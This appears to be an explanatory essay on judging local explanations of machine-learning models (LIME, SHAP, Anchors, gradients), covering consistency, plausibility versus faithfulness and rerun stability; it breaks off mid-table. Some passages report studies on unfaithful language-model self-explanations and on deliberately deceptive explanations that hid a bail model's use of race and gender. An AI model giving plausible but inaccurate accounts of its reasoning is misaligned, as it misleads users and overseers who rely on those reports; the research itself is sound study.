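# Evaluating the consistency of local explanations across many model predictions

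## What is a local explanation, and what can it be consistent with?

A local explanation states why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for one input. For example, a bank that scores loan applications with a model might tell an applicant that her open car loan raised her score by ten points. A global explanation describes the whole model, which is much harder when the model is a deep neural network or an ensemble of several hundred decision trees. As Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) explain in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, local methods rely on the hope that even when the whole model is too complex to describe, its behaviour near one case may depend on a few features in a simple way. They add that one can start by explaining single cases, then groups of cases, and finally the model.

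Anyone who does this ends up with many explanations and needs a way to judge them. Researchers often ask whether the explanations are "consistent", but the word has several meanings in this literature, and an explainer can be consistent in one sense but not in another.

### A small loan model

The notation follows *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022). A model *f* takes an input *x* and returns a prediction *f(x)*. An explainer *e* is a procedure that returns a local explanation *e(x)* for *x*.

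Take an imaginary lender whose model uses two features. The first, *h*, is the length of the applicant's credit history, from 0 (none) to 1 (ten years or more). The second, *l*, is the size of any loan the applicant already has, from 0 (none) to 1 (the largest the lender tolerates). The score is

$$f(h,l) = 20 + 70h + 40l - 80hl$$

and the lender approves every application that scores 40 or more. Because of the last term, the effect of a loan depends on the history. For a newcomer a full-size open loan adds 40 points, while for someone with ten years of history it takes 40 away. Suppose that past applicants fall into four equally large groups: no history and no loan (20 points), no history and a full-size loan (60), ten years and no loan (90), ten years and a full-size loan (50). The average score is 55.

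Ana has no history and a full-size loan, so she scores 60 and is approved. Ben has ten years of history and a full-size loan, so he scores 50 and is also approved. Carla has neither, so she scores 20 and is rejected. No real lender could write its model on one line like this, but having the formula lets us check what each explainer returns.

### What four explainers return

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many altered copies of the input, in each of which some features keep their value and others do not. With tabular data, as Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, describe it, the replacement is either a randomly drawn value or a fixed reference value. LIME then queries the model on every copy, gives each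 copy *z* a weight π that shrinks with its distance *D* from the original, and fits a simple linear model *g* by minimising the weighted squared error:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *z′* records which features the copy kept, and σ sets how wide a neighbourhood counts as local. The explanation consists of the coefficients of *g*, and a cap on the number of features keeps it short.

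For Ana, "replacing" a feature means switching it to its other extreme. Her unaltered application scores 60, the copy without the loan 20, the copy with a ten-year history 50, and the copy with both changes 90. If the weights are 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/9, the best linear fit gives her loan +20 and her lack of history −10. Her fitted score is 55, five points off, because a linear model of this kind cannot reproduce the interaction between the two features. The coefficients also depend strongly on the width σ. If the neighbourhood is widened until all four versions count equally, the coefficient for the loan falls to zero and the one for her lack of history falls to −30.

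SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and borrows its arithmetic from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payout among the players. In SHAP the players are the features, and the payout is the gap between this prediction and the average one. Write *f_x(S)* for the expected prediction when one knows only the features in the set *S*, *F* for the set of all features, and *M* for their number. The attribution of feature *i* is

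$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(S\cup\{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in the expected prediction when feature *i* becomes known in addition to the features in *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. So φ is the average of this change over all possible orderings of the features.

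With two features there are only two orders. Start from the average of 55. Learning first that Ana has no history moves the expected score to 40, and learning of her loan then lifts it to 60: history −15, loan +20. In the other order the loan leaves the expectation at 55 and the missing history raises it to 60: loan 0, history +5. Averaged, her history gets −5 and her loan +10. These add up to 5, which is 60 minus the baseline of 55, and they must, since SHAP values always satisfy

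$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i} \phi_i, \qquad \phi_0 = E[f(z)]$$

An exact calculation has to go through every subset of features, so software approximates, often by treating the features as independent. Kernel SHAP, one of the approximations Lundberg and Lee propose, is LIME's weighted regression with different weights.

SHAP values are easy to misread. The −5 for Ana's missing history compares her with the average applicant. It does not mean that a longer history would help her. Ten years of history would lower her score from 60 to 50.

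Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed two years after LIME, returns a rule instead of numbers. The rule is a list of conditions that the input meets, chosen so that other inputs meeting them nearly always get the same prediction. Its precision is the probability of that sameness over altered inputs *z* drawn from a distribution *D* with the conditions of rule *A* held fixed:

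$$\text{prec}(A) = E_{D(z|A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\bigr]$$

The search starts from an empty rule, adds one condition at a time, and stops when the rule's precision exceeds a threshold with high confidence. Ribeiro and colleagues set this threshold at 95 per cent. Among rules that qualify, priority goes to those with larger coverage, meaning the share of inputs to which the rule applies. For Ana, the empty rule has a precision of 75 per cent, since the lender approves three of the four groups. "No history" has a lower precision, 50 per cent. "Full-size open loan" reaches 100 per cent and covers half of all applicants, so it becomes her anchor. For Ben, "full-size open loan" and "ten years of history" tie, and the definition doesn't specify which to use.

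Ribeiro and colleagues also tried Anchors on loan data from the Lending Club website, using a model of 400 boosted decision trees that predicted late payment or default. One anchor for a bad loan was a FICO score (a common American credit score) of 649 or less. An anchor for a good loan combined a FICO score between 649 and 699 with a loan of between $5,400 and $10,000.

Gradient explanations are the oldest of the four. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, defined the explanation of a prediction as the derivative of the model's class probability at that input, with one entry per feature. The sign of an entry shows whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output, and its size shows by how much. For the loan score, the entries are 70 − 80*l* for history and 40 − 80*h* for the loan, so Ana's are −10 and +40.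 A gradient has no baseline and, as Dasgupta and colleagues point out, determines a function only up to an added constant, so two inputs can have the same gradient but different predictions. A common variant, which *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) lists alongside the plain gradient, multiplies each entry by the input's own value. This makes Ana's history entry zero, because her history is zero.

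The results for all three applicants, with the history entry before the loan entry:

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| History, loan | none, full-size | ten years, full-size | none, none |
| Score | 60 (approve) | 50 (approve) | 20 (refuse) |
| LIME | −10, +20 | +10, −20 | −50, −20 |
| SHAP | −5, +10 | +5, −10 | −25, −10 |
| Gradient | −10, +40 | −10, −40 | +70, +40 |
| Anchors | full-size loan → approve | full-size loan → approve, or ten years → approve | no history and no loan → refuse |

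LIME, SHAP and gradients all produce feature attributions, which give a number for each feature's contribution. A counterfactual explanation is instead a nearby input that gets a different prediction. For example, if Carla had three years of history and nothing else changed, she would have scored 41 and got the loan. Carrillo and colleagues note that counterfactuals give people something to act on after an unfavourable decision. A self-explanation is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. If the lender had a language model read Carla's file, the model might add that it advised against the loan because she had never borrowed before. That explanation is also an output of the model, and no regression or derivative links it to the computation behind the advice.

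### Why one explanation is not enough

Suppose the lender's auditor sees only Ana's explanation. LIME, SHAP and the gradient all correctly show that her open loan raises her score. The auditor can't conclude from this that existing debt raises everyone's score, because all three methods show that Ben's identical loan lowers his. Carla's explanation would not settle how debt affects scores either. Her LIME and SHAP values for the loan are negative because she has no loan, and a reader who forgot that would wrongly group her with Ben.

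The same thing happens with real models. Baehrens and colleagues explained a classifier that separated one species of iris, *versicolor*, from two others. A *setosa* flower counted as "not versicolor" because its petals were smaller, and a *virginica* because its petals were larger. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues show two LIME explanations of a network that judged the sentiment of sentences. In one, the word "not" contributes to a positive verdict because the sentence contains "not bad", and a reader who applied that to the other sentence would be wrong. They call this problem unclear coverage, meaning that a set of local weights doesn't show where it stops applying. An anchor does specify where it applies. Ana's rule correctly predicts Ben's approval, but it excludes half of the applicants, including Carla, and it doesn't show that the loan moves the two scores in opposite directions.

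In the earlier LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that an explanation can be faithful near one input without being faithful everywhere, since a feature can matter locally but not globally, or the reverse. They also wrote that explaining a single prediction is not enough to assess a whole model.

A single accurate explanation can still refute a general claim. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation of one post listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the decisive words, which refutes the claim that the classifier relies on religious content alone. The evidence that the problem was widespread came from the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

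### Five senses of "consistency"

Researchers use "consistency", or a similar term, for at least five different ways of comparing explanations.

- Rerun stability: the explainer gives the same explanation when someone runs it again on the same input and model. LIME draws fresh random copies of Ana's application each time, and her loan should still come out near +20.
- Similar-case stability: similar inputs receive similar explanations. An applicant who differs from Ana only in owing slightly less should get nearly the same explanation as she does.
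- Explainer agreement: different explainers give similar explanations of the same prediction. Ben's credit history fails here, with +10 from LIME, +5 from SHAP and −10 from the gradient.
- Cross-model agreement: separately trained models with similar accuracy receive similar explanations. If the lender retrains on the same records and gets an equally accurate model, Ana's loan should still count in her favour.
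- Predictive consistency: inputs given the same explanation also receive the same prediction. An explainer that returned only "no credit history" for both Ana and Carla would fail, since one gets the loan and the other does not.

An explainer can be fully consistent in one of these senses and not at all in another. One that printed "credit history" for every applicant would be perfectly stable across reruns and similar cases but worthless, and only a check of predictive consistency would reveal this. An inconsistency is also not always a fault in the explainer. Two equally accurate models may work differently, in which case accurate explanations of them should differ. Ben's three history numbers are likewise all correct. They differ because the gradient measures the effect of a small change from his actual application, while LIME and SHAP average over applications in which he has no loan.

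Rerun stability matters in practice mostly for methods that sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sources of uncertainty in how LIME fits its explanations. Knab and colleagues report that LIME's output can vary with reruns, small changes to the input, and the underlying model. They add that the person reading the explanation often cannot tell which of these caused a difference.

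Terms differ between authors. Dasgupta and colleagues use "consistency" for predictive consistency, which they define as a measurable probability. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, uses "consistency" for rerun stability and "continuity" for similar-case stability.

The SHAP literature uses "consistency" in another sense, unrelated to these five. Lundberg and Lee's "consistency" is an axiom about one input and two models. If a feature contributes at least as much in the second model as in the first, whatever other features are present, then its attribution must not be lower in the second. For example, if the lender revises its model and an open loan never contributes less than before, the attribution of Ana's loan must not fall. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) notes that game theorists call this property monotonicity.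 Lundberg and Lee state that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy this axiom, sum to the prediction, and give absent features zero. They rely on older game-theory results, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) remarks that they supplied no proof of their own. The axiom does not guarantee rerun stability, because software that estimates SHAP values by sampling can return different estimates on different runs.

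### Plausibility and faithfulness

None of these comparisons establishes whether an explanation is good. Researchers judge that by two standards, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Researchers often measure it by how well the explanation matches people's existing beliefs or human-written reasons. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's prediction depends on.

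A loan officer would readily accept the explanation that Ana's existing debt lowered her score, because debt usually does. But that explanation is false of this model, which gives her 40 points more with the loan than without it. The faithful explanation, that the debt raised her score, looks like a mistake. Dembinsky and colleagues, drawing on earlier work in language processing, note that plausibility and faithfulness do not necessarily go together. They also point out that when an explanation looks strange, the explainer may have failed, or it may have worked properly and exposed a strange model, and someone inspecting it by eye can't tell which from the explanation alone.

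Should we judge a local explanation by its fit with what people already believe, or by its coherence with other explanations and with the model's predictions? And what can we learn about a model from many local explanations together, given how little we learn from Ana's alone?

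## Should an explanation be judged by whether it matches what people already believe?

Many researchers judge explanations much as the loan officer judges Ana's. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, use the term "alignment metrics" for tests that compare explanations with prior knowledge. A popular one for image classifiers is the Pointing Game. Annotators draw a box around the object in each picture, and the explainer gives every pixel an attribution. The explainer's score is the share of pictures in which the pixel with the highest attribution falls inside the box.

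The annotators never look at the model, and the main objection to plausibility starts from there. There are still good reasons to consult people.

### What people contribute

An explanation is no use to a reader who can't follow it. A printout of every weight in a neural network would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) therefore count an explanation as successful only if it is faithful, the model's prediction is accurate, and the user understands the explanation and uses it properly.

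Readers can also misunderstand an explanation that is literally true. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines text classifiers made of two parts. A selector highlights some of the words, and a predictor then classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers generally accept the highlights as faithful because the predictor sees nothing else. But the selector could choose the class itself and encode it in the highlights, for example by highlighting words near the beginning of a text for one class and near the end for the other. A reader would assume that the meaning of the words determined the class, when their position did.

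To see whether this could happen, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to predict the classifiers' outputs from the pattern of highlighting, with the words removed. Its accuracy reached 69 per cent on film reviews, where chance would give 50, and 42 per cent on news articles, where chance would give 25. They note that the predictors could have used such a code, but that the results don't prove they did. They conclude that an explanation must be faithful and that what readers take it to mean must also match what happened in the model.

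That is a reason to study how people read explanations, but not yet a reason to prefer the ones they expect. An explanation such as "the classifier looked at the snow" is easy to understand but may still surprise everyone.

A better argument for plausibility is that people know things about the world that scores computed from the model don't capture. The LIME paper, by Ribeiro and colleagues, shows that even ordinary knowledge can be useful. Their newsgroup classifier relied on misleading words like "Posting". They removed many such words from the training data and trained a second classifier, which scored 88.6 per cent on held-out posts, against 94 for the original. But on a new collection of web pages about atheism and Christianity, the second classifier scored 69.0 per cent and the original 57.3. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have deployed the worse one. Crowd workers who knew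 the basics of religion, but were not experts in machine learning, compared explanations of a handful of posts and were good at picking the better classifier. In another experiment, workers marked words that the worse classifier should not use, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without them. After three rounds, each taking under four minutes, the classifier did much better on the web pages.

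Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that human knowledge is indispensable for spotting a model's errors. An explanation derived from the model alone adds no information about the correct answer beyond what the model already provides, so it can't reveal where the model is wrong. Someone who sees the prediction and has no beliefs about the task does best to accept it.

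Their illustration is an alien who understands no human language and sorts articles by topic with a model's help. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string of letters with the sports category, but not whether it should. The proof assumes that the prediction is already the best answer anyone could extract from the model. Under that assumption, the same reasoning applies to a large collection of explanations. Comparing a thousand of them can't show that the model is right about the world, because they all come from *f*. Showing that requires outside knowledge, either as beliefs or as cases with known answers.

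### A true report of a strange model

Plausibility is still not a test of faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020; NLP is natural language processing) argues that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model that well wouldn't need the explanation. Human annotations don't help, since annotators can only record what a model ought to use. A model's mistakes need explaining too, and people's reasons for the right answer are a poor guide to the model's reasons for a wrong one. Jacovi and Goldberg object only to presenting a measure of plausibility as a measure of faithfulness.

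The problem is worst when someone has trained the explainer to be plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then explains each of a model's decisions. Its explanations will sound sensible whatever the model did. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, see the same danger in the self-explanations of language models. These models learn first from human writing and then from feedback in which people reward answers that seem coherent to them. Both stages favour explanations that resemble human reasoning. Even if faithful self-explanations often resembled human reasons, the resemblance would not make them faithful.

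Wang and Wang built a case in which they knew the right explanation. They trained a linear model to recognise handwritten digits. In such a model, each pixel contributes its value times its weight to the score of a class, so they could read the contributions off directly. An explanation made up of these contributions scored 100 per cent in the Pointing Game. Wang and Wang then changed the weights so that the top-left pixel, far from any digit, contributed the most to the score of every class. The change raised all ten scores equally, so the model's predictions and its accuracy of 79.51 per cent stayed the same. The explanation still listed the true contributions, but its Pointing Game score fell to zero.

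Most people would ask why the model chose 7 rather than 1, and the corner pixel is arguably irrelevant to that question. An explanation that compared the two classes would leave the pixel out because its contributions to their scores cancel. The example therefore shows less about decisions than about scores. But the explanation of the class score was exactly right both times, and comparing it with a box drawn around the digit would not show that.

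A second demonstration used VGG-16, a standard image network, with random weights and no training. It classified 0.1 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly. Wang and Wang then altered the photographs, too slightly for people to see, to raise the network's score for the right class. The untrained network then classified 99.96 per cent correctly, compared with 72 per cent for a trained network on unaltered photographs. Heat maps from Grad-CAM, a widely used explainer for image networks, picked out the objects neatly for the trained network but not for the untrained one. The untidy maps may be accurate, even though someone judging by eye would blame Grad-CAM for them. There is no reason to expect a dog-shaped map from a network that has random weights and responds to invisible changes. However, Wang and Wang did not establish that the untidy maps were accurate.

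Measuring whether explanations help people do their work does not test whether they accurately describe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the predictions that come with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

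### Huskies, wolves and snow

In the best-known experiment on this subject, from the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression on features from an existing image network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's appearance.

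They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, explained why, and described how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. Three independent evaluators decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

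| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no comparison group that simply looked at the photographs again, so some of the change may come from having longer to think. The students were also unusually well trained for the task. But the shift is large, and its direction makes sense because the students knew that snow is not part of a wolf and used that knowledge to reject the classifier.

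Suppose now that someone had used the same knowledge to grade LIME. Wang and Wang set out the possibilities in a table of sensible and flawed models with faithful and unfaithful explanations. Applied to the wolves, and simplified so that an explanation highlights either the animal or the snow, it looks like this:

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible classifier, which uses the animal | Highlights the animal. Looks right. | Highlights the snow. Looks wrong. |
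| Flawed classifier, which uses the snow | Highlights the snow. Looks wrong. | Highlights the animal. Looks right. |

Judging explanations by plausibility gives the correct grade in the top row and the wrong one in the bottom row. LIME's explanations of the wolf classifier belong at the bottom left, because they accurately describe a flawed model but seem implausible. Real cases don't always fit this pattern. An explainer might highlight the ears when a sensible classifier used the muzzle, and nobody would notice. An unfaithful explanation of a flawed classifier could highlight anything, so Wang and Wang mark that result as uncertain.

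Under some assumptions, plausibility is at least weak evidence of faithfulness. Suppose that nine classifiers in ten are sensible, that nine explanations in ten are faithful, and that the two are independent. Then 82 per cent of explanations look right (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and nearly 99 per cent of those are faithful, compared with 90 per cent of all explanations. Of the 18 per cent that look wrong, half are faithful reports of flawed classifiers, so a strange explanation is equally likely to come from a bad explainer or a bad model. For the flawed classifiers alone, however, every explanation that looks right is unfaithful. A plausible explanation is therefore reassuring only if most classifiers are assumed to be sensible, which is usually what an audit is meant to find out.

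Wang and Wang draw a firmer conclusion from their own examples, that a mismatch between an explanation and prior knowledge should count against the model, not the explanation. That is correct only if the explanation is faithful. Once someone has established that it is, the right-hand column of the table no longer applies, and if the explanation highlights snow, the classifier uses snow. People can then use their prior beliefs to judge the model, as the 27 students did, but they can't use those beliefs to establish that the explanation is faithful.

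The evidence for faithfulness has to come from the model. In the wolf experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues had built the flaw in and confirmed it on other photographs. In a separate test, they applied LIME to text classifiers restricted to at most ten features for any one input, so that they knew which features mattered. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of them on average. This test compared the explanations with facts about the model rather than opinions about what it should do. Bove and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness before assessing anything else about an explanation, partly because developers can do it without recruiting users. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that the result will rarely be a yes or no, since an explainer may be faithful enough for one model or group of inputs but not for another.

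People can misjudge a model even when the explanation they are given is faithful. Chen and colleagues discuss a classifier for fake hotel reviews that treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of deception. The fake reviews in the data came from crowd workers writing about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or the neighbourhood. On this account the word is informative, at least within that dataset, even though most people would call the explanation absurd. Chen and colleagues separate tasks in which human labels define the right answer, such as recognising objects, from tasks in which people don't know the answer either, such as detecting lies or predicting reoffending. A surprising explanation is a strong reason to suspect the model in the first group, which includes telling a husky from a wolf, but in the second group it may be something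 worth learning.

### How prior beliefs affect trust

User studies suggest that people rarely judge a model and its explanation separately. Chen and colleagues asked 242 crowd workers to use a person's age and education to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker saw eight profiles, each with a prediction and an explanation naming one of the two features as more important. The researchers wrote the predictions and explanations themselves, without a real model, to control which ones agreed with common beliefs. The features had their usual names for 136 workers and were labelled only "feature A" and "feature B" for the other 106.

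Workers who didn't know what the features were agreed with the predictions 70.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 per cent for those who did. Someone who ignored the model and assumed that education raises income would have agreed with four of the eight predictions, so the workers who knew the features were close to following their own opinions. The study measured agreement, not accuracy, so it can't show which group would have made better decisions about real people.

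To isolate the effect of the explanation, Chen and colleagues looked at the 70 workers who had said beforehand that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When the prediction fitted these beliefs and the explanation named education, the workers agreed with the prediction 90.7 per cent of the time. When the explanation instead named age and implied that being younger raises income, agreement with the same prediction was 83.6 per cent, a statistically significant but modest difference. Agreement fell to 25 per cent or less when the prediction went against their beliefs. In this task, prior beliefs affected agreement mostly through the prediction, and the explanation changed a minority of decisions.

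Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, recruited experts, 22 doctors and 22 computer science students, and showed them chest X-rays that a model had supposedly sorted into pneumonia and collapsed lung. Each X-ray came with a highlighted region, either medically relevant or not, and a faithfulness score close to 0 or 1. The researchers had told participants that this score is the share of slightly altered inputs on which the explanation reproduces the model's output. Participants then rated whether they would recommend the model, on a scale from −2 to +2. The models and explanations were again made up.

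| Change in the explanation | Effect on doctors' trust | Effect on students' trust |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant instead of irrelevant region, high faithfulness score | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| Relevant instead of irrelevant region, low faithfulness score | +1.11 | 0 |
| High instead of low faithfulness score, relevant region | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| High instead of low faithfulness score, irrelevant region | +0.11 | +0.09 |

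Only the first two effects on doctors are significant after correction for the number of tests. The second is troubling because a relevant highlighted region raised doctors' trust by more than a point even when the faithfulness score was near zero. With a score that low, the region doesn't show what the model used, so its relevance is no reason for trust. One doctor described the criterion as "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy", which is a sensible question once the explanation is known to be faithful.

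Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for that is weaker. None of the students' responses to the X-rays differed significantly between conditions. In the study's butterfly task, where the doctors were the laypeople, one of the two comparisons for the faithfulness score reached significance. The finding about experts held in every comparison, including those in which the students had just learned to tell the butterflies apart, so a few minutes of teaching was apparently enough to produce the bias.

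If people trust explanations that match their beliefs, someone who wants a bad model accepted can supply such explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tried this with 47 law students who were familiar with bail decisions. The students first marked which of 37 facts about defendants a model should use and which it should not. All of them said the model should not use race or gender. They most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

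Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. It predicted outcomes with 83 per cent accuracy. They also wrote three sets of rules to explain it. These were global explanations, but they raise the same problem as local ones. In a second round, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

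| What the students saw | Same verdict as the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race and gender and with the wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with neither | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with the wanted facts only | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten students per group, one person moves a percentage by roughly ten points, so the gap between 70 and 88 means little, but the gap between 10 and 70 is hard to attribute to chance. The students' beliefs guided them well when the explanation mentioned race and gender, but failed them when it left those out. All three sets of rules imitated the model's verdicts almost perfectly, because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the imitation can be perfect. If two features always have the same value, a rule about one gives the same verdicts as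 a model that uses only the other. An explanation can therefore match every prediction in the data and still name the wrong cause. The students had read a warning that the rules showed correlations, not causes, but it evidently didn't keep them from being misled.

Six more students could explore several explanations of the model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests the deception depended on each student seeing a single, carefully chosen explanation.

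### Teaching and persuasion

Agarwal and colleagues defend plausibility for some purposes. A student who asks a language model for the value of 5! wants to see that 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. The model may have recalled the answer from memory or produced it by a process unlike anything people do, and a faithful account of how it did so would teach the student nothing about factorials. Agarwal and colleagues also favor plausibility for storytelling and other creative uses, but argue that faithfulness must come first in medicine, law and finance.

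The factorial example is convincing, but the worked solution explains why 120 is the right answer, not why the model gave it. We can judge the solution like a textbook, by whether it is correct and clear. This standard conflicts with faithfulness only if someone presents the solution as a record of how the model reached its answer.

Persuasion is harder to defend. Anyone who offers an explanation as the reason for a decision is making a claim about that decision, and a false claim does more harm when it is persuasive. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it has legal consequences and gives the judge no reason to look further. In a medical example from Agarwal and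 colleagues, a model's stated reasons for predicting epilepsy are blood counts and hormone levels, but it actually relies on the weekday of the appointment. The doctor has no reason to be suspicious and may treat the patient accordingly. Choosing explanations for their effect on listeners also denies them the chance to object to the real grounds for a decision.

A false explanation can do harm even if it makes people comfortable with an accurate model, because people act on explanations. Suppose the lender tells Ana that her open loan counted against her, as everyone would expect. She pays it off before she applies again. Her score drops from 60 to 20, and the lender turns her down.

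## Does an explanation survive a rerun, a similar case, another method or a retrained model?

An auditor can compare explanations with one another even if people's expectations can't show whether an explanation is faithful. This requires no annotators and no opinion about what the model should do. The auditor changes one thing at a time (the explanation method's random draws, the case, the method itself or the model) and checks whether the explanation changes too. The meaning of a mismatch depends on which of these the auditor changed.

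### Rerunning the explainer

When someone reruns an explainer on the same model and input, any difference in the explanation comes from the explainer's own random draws. LIME fits a linear model to randomly altered copies of the input, so the linear model changes with each new set of copies.

Ana's application shows how much this can matter. The LIME values given earlier, +20 for her loan and −10 for her lack of history, assume that the application's four possible versions come up equally often. If LIME draws only ten copies, about one run in eighteen will contain no copy in which both features have changed. A linear model then fits the other three versions perfectly, with +40 for the loan and +10 for the lack of history. If the version with both changes instead comes up four times and the others twice each, the best fit is +12 for the loan and −18 for the lack of history.

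This happens because history and debt interact. If their effects added up, a linear model would fit all four versions exactly, and the mix of copies would make no difference. LIME's variation between runs therefore depends on how many copies it draws and on how badly a linear model fits the neighbourhood.

Drawing more copies makes explanations more consistent between reruns. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) increased LIME's sample until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, and settled on 3,000 copies per case for two tabular datasets. One of these had only seven features, so their SHAP software could use all 128 subsets to compute exact values without sampling, and a rerun would give the same result. A plain gradient doesn't involve sampling either.

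A common measure of rerun stability is the mean L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two lists of attributions. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, compare one explanation with *m* reruns:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert e_0(x)-e_j(x)\rVert_1$$

Here *e_j(x)* is the explanation that the explainer returns with random seed *j*. Ana's two unlucky runs differ by 28 points on each feature, so their distance is 56. The number depends on the scale of the attributions, which makes it a poor way to compare LIME with SHAP. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, instead average the cosine similarity over all pairs of runs:

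$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine does not depend on the overall size of the attributions. It is 1 when two lists are proportional and −1 when they are exact opposites. For Ana's two runs it is 0.35. Other researchers report the variance of each feature's score, or the share of top-ranked features that two runs have in common. If only the top feature is counted, Ana's runs have no overlap, because her loan ranks first in one and her history in the other.

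With realistic samples, the differences are usually much smaller. Dai and colleagues reran six explainers five times per case on three datasets about people. The distances between the repeated explanations were mostly very low. Only MAPLE, another explainer that fits simple local models, often had larger ones.

### Is a ranking more than noise?

Whether a given amount of variation matters depends on the gaps between features. If a feature's score moves by three points from run to run, its rank is safe when the next feature is thirty points behind, but not when it is one point behind. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, built a measure around this. They ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 cases from each of four tabular datasets. For every case they smoothed a feature's 50 scores into a probability curve, and then calculated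 the distance between the curves *p* and *q* of two features:

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int \min(p(x),q(x))\,dx}{\int \max(p(x),q(x))\,dx}$$

The fraction is the area the two curves share, divided by the area they cover together. The distance is therefore 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that don't overlap. Conti and colleagues sort the features by average score and find the longest list of top features in which every pair is at least 0.9 apart. They call an explanation *k*-stable if that list has *k* features.

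When both curves are normal with the same standard deviation, a distance of 0.9 means their averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. Suppose Ana's loan averages 20 points and her lack of history 10, ignoring signs. If each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the distance is 0.95 and the order counts as reliable. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the distance falls to 0.81, which is too low for the order to count as reliable.

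For a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), SHAP's rankings were more stable than LIME's. The table gives the share of cases in which one explainer's *k* was at least as large as the other's, so ties count in both columns.

| Dataset | SHAP at least as stable as LIME | LIME at least as stable as SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Churn | 100% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% |
| Heart Disease | 74% | 36% |
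| Mobile | 96% | 16% |

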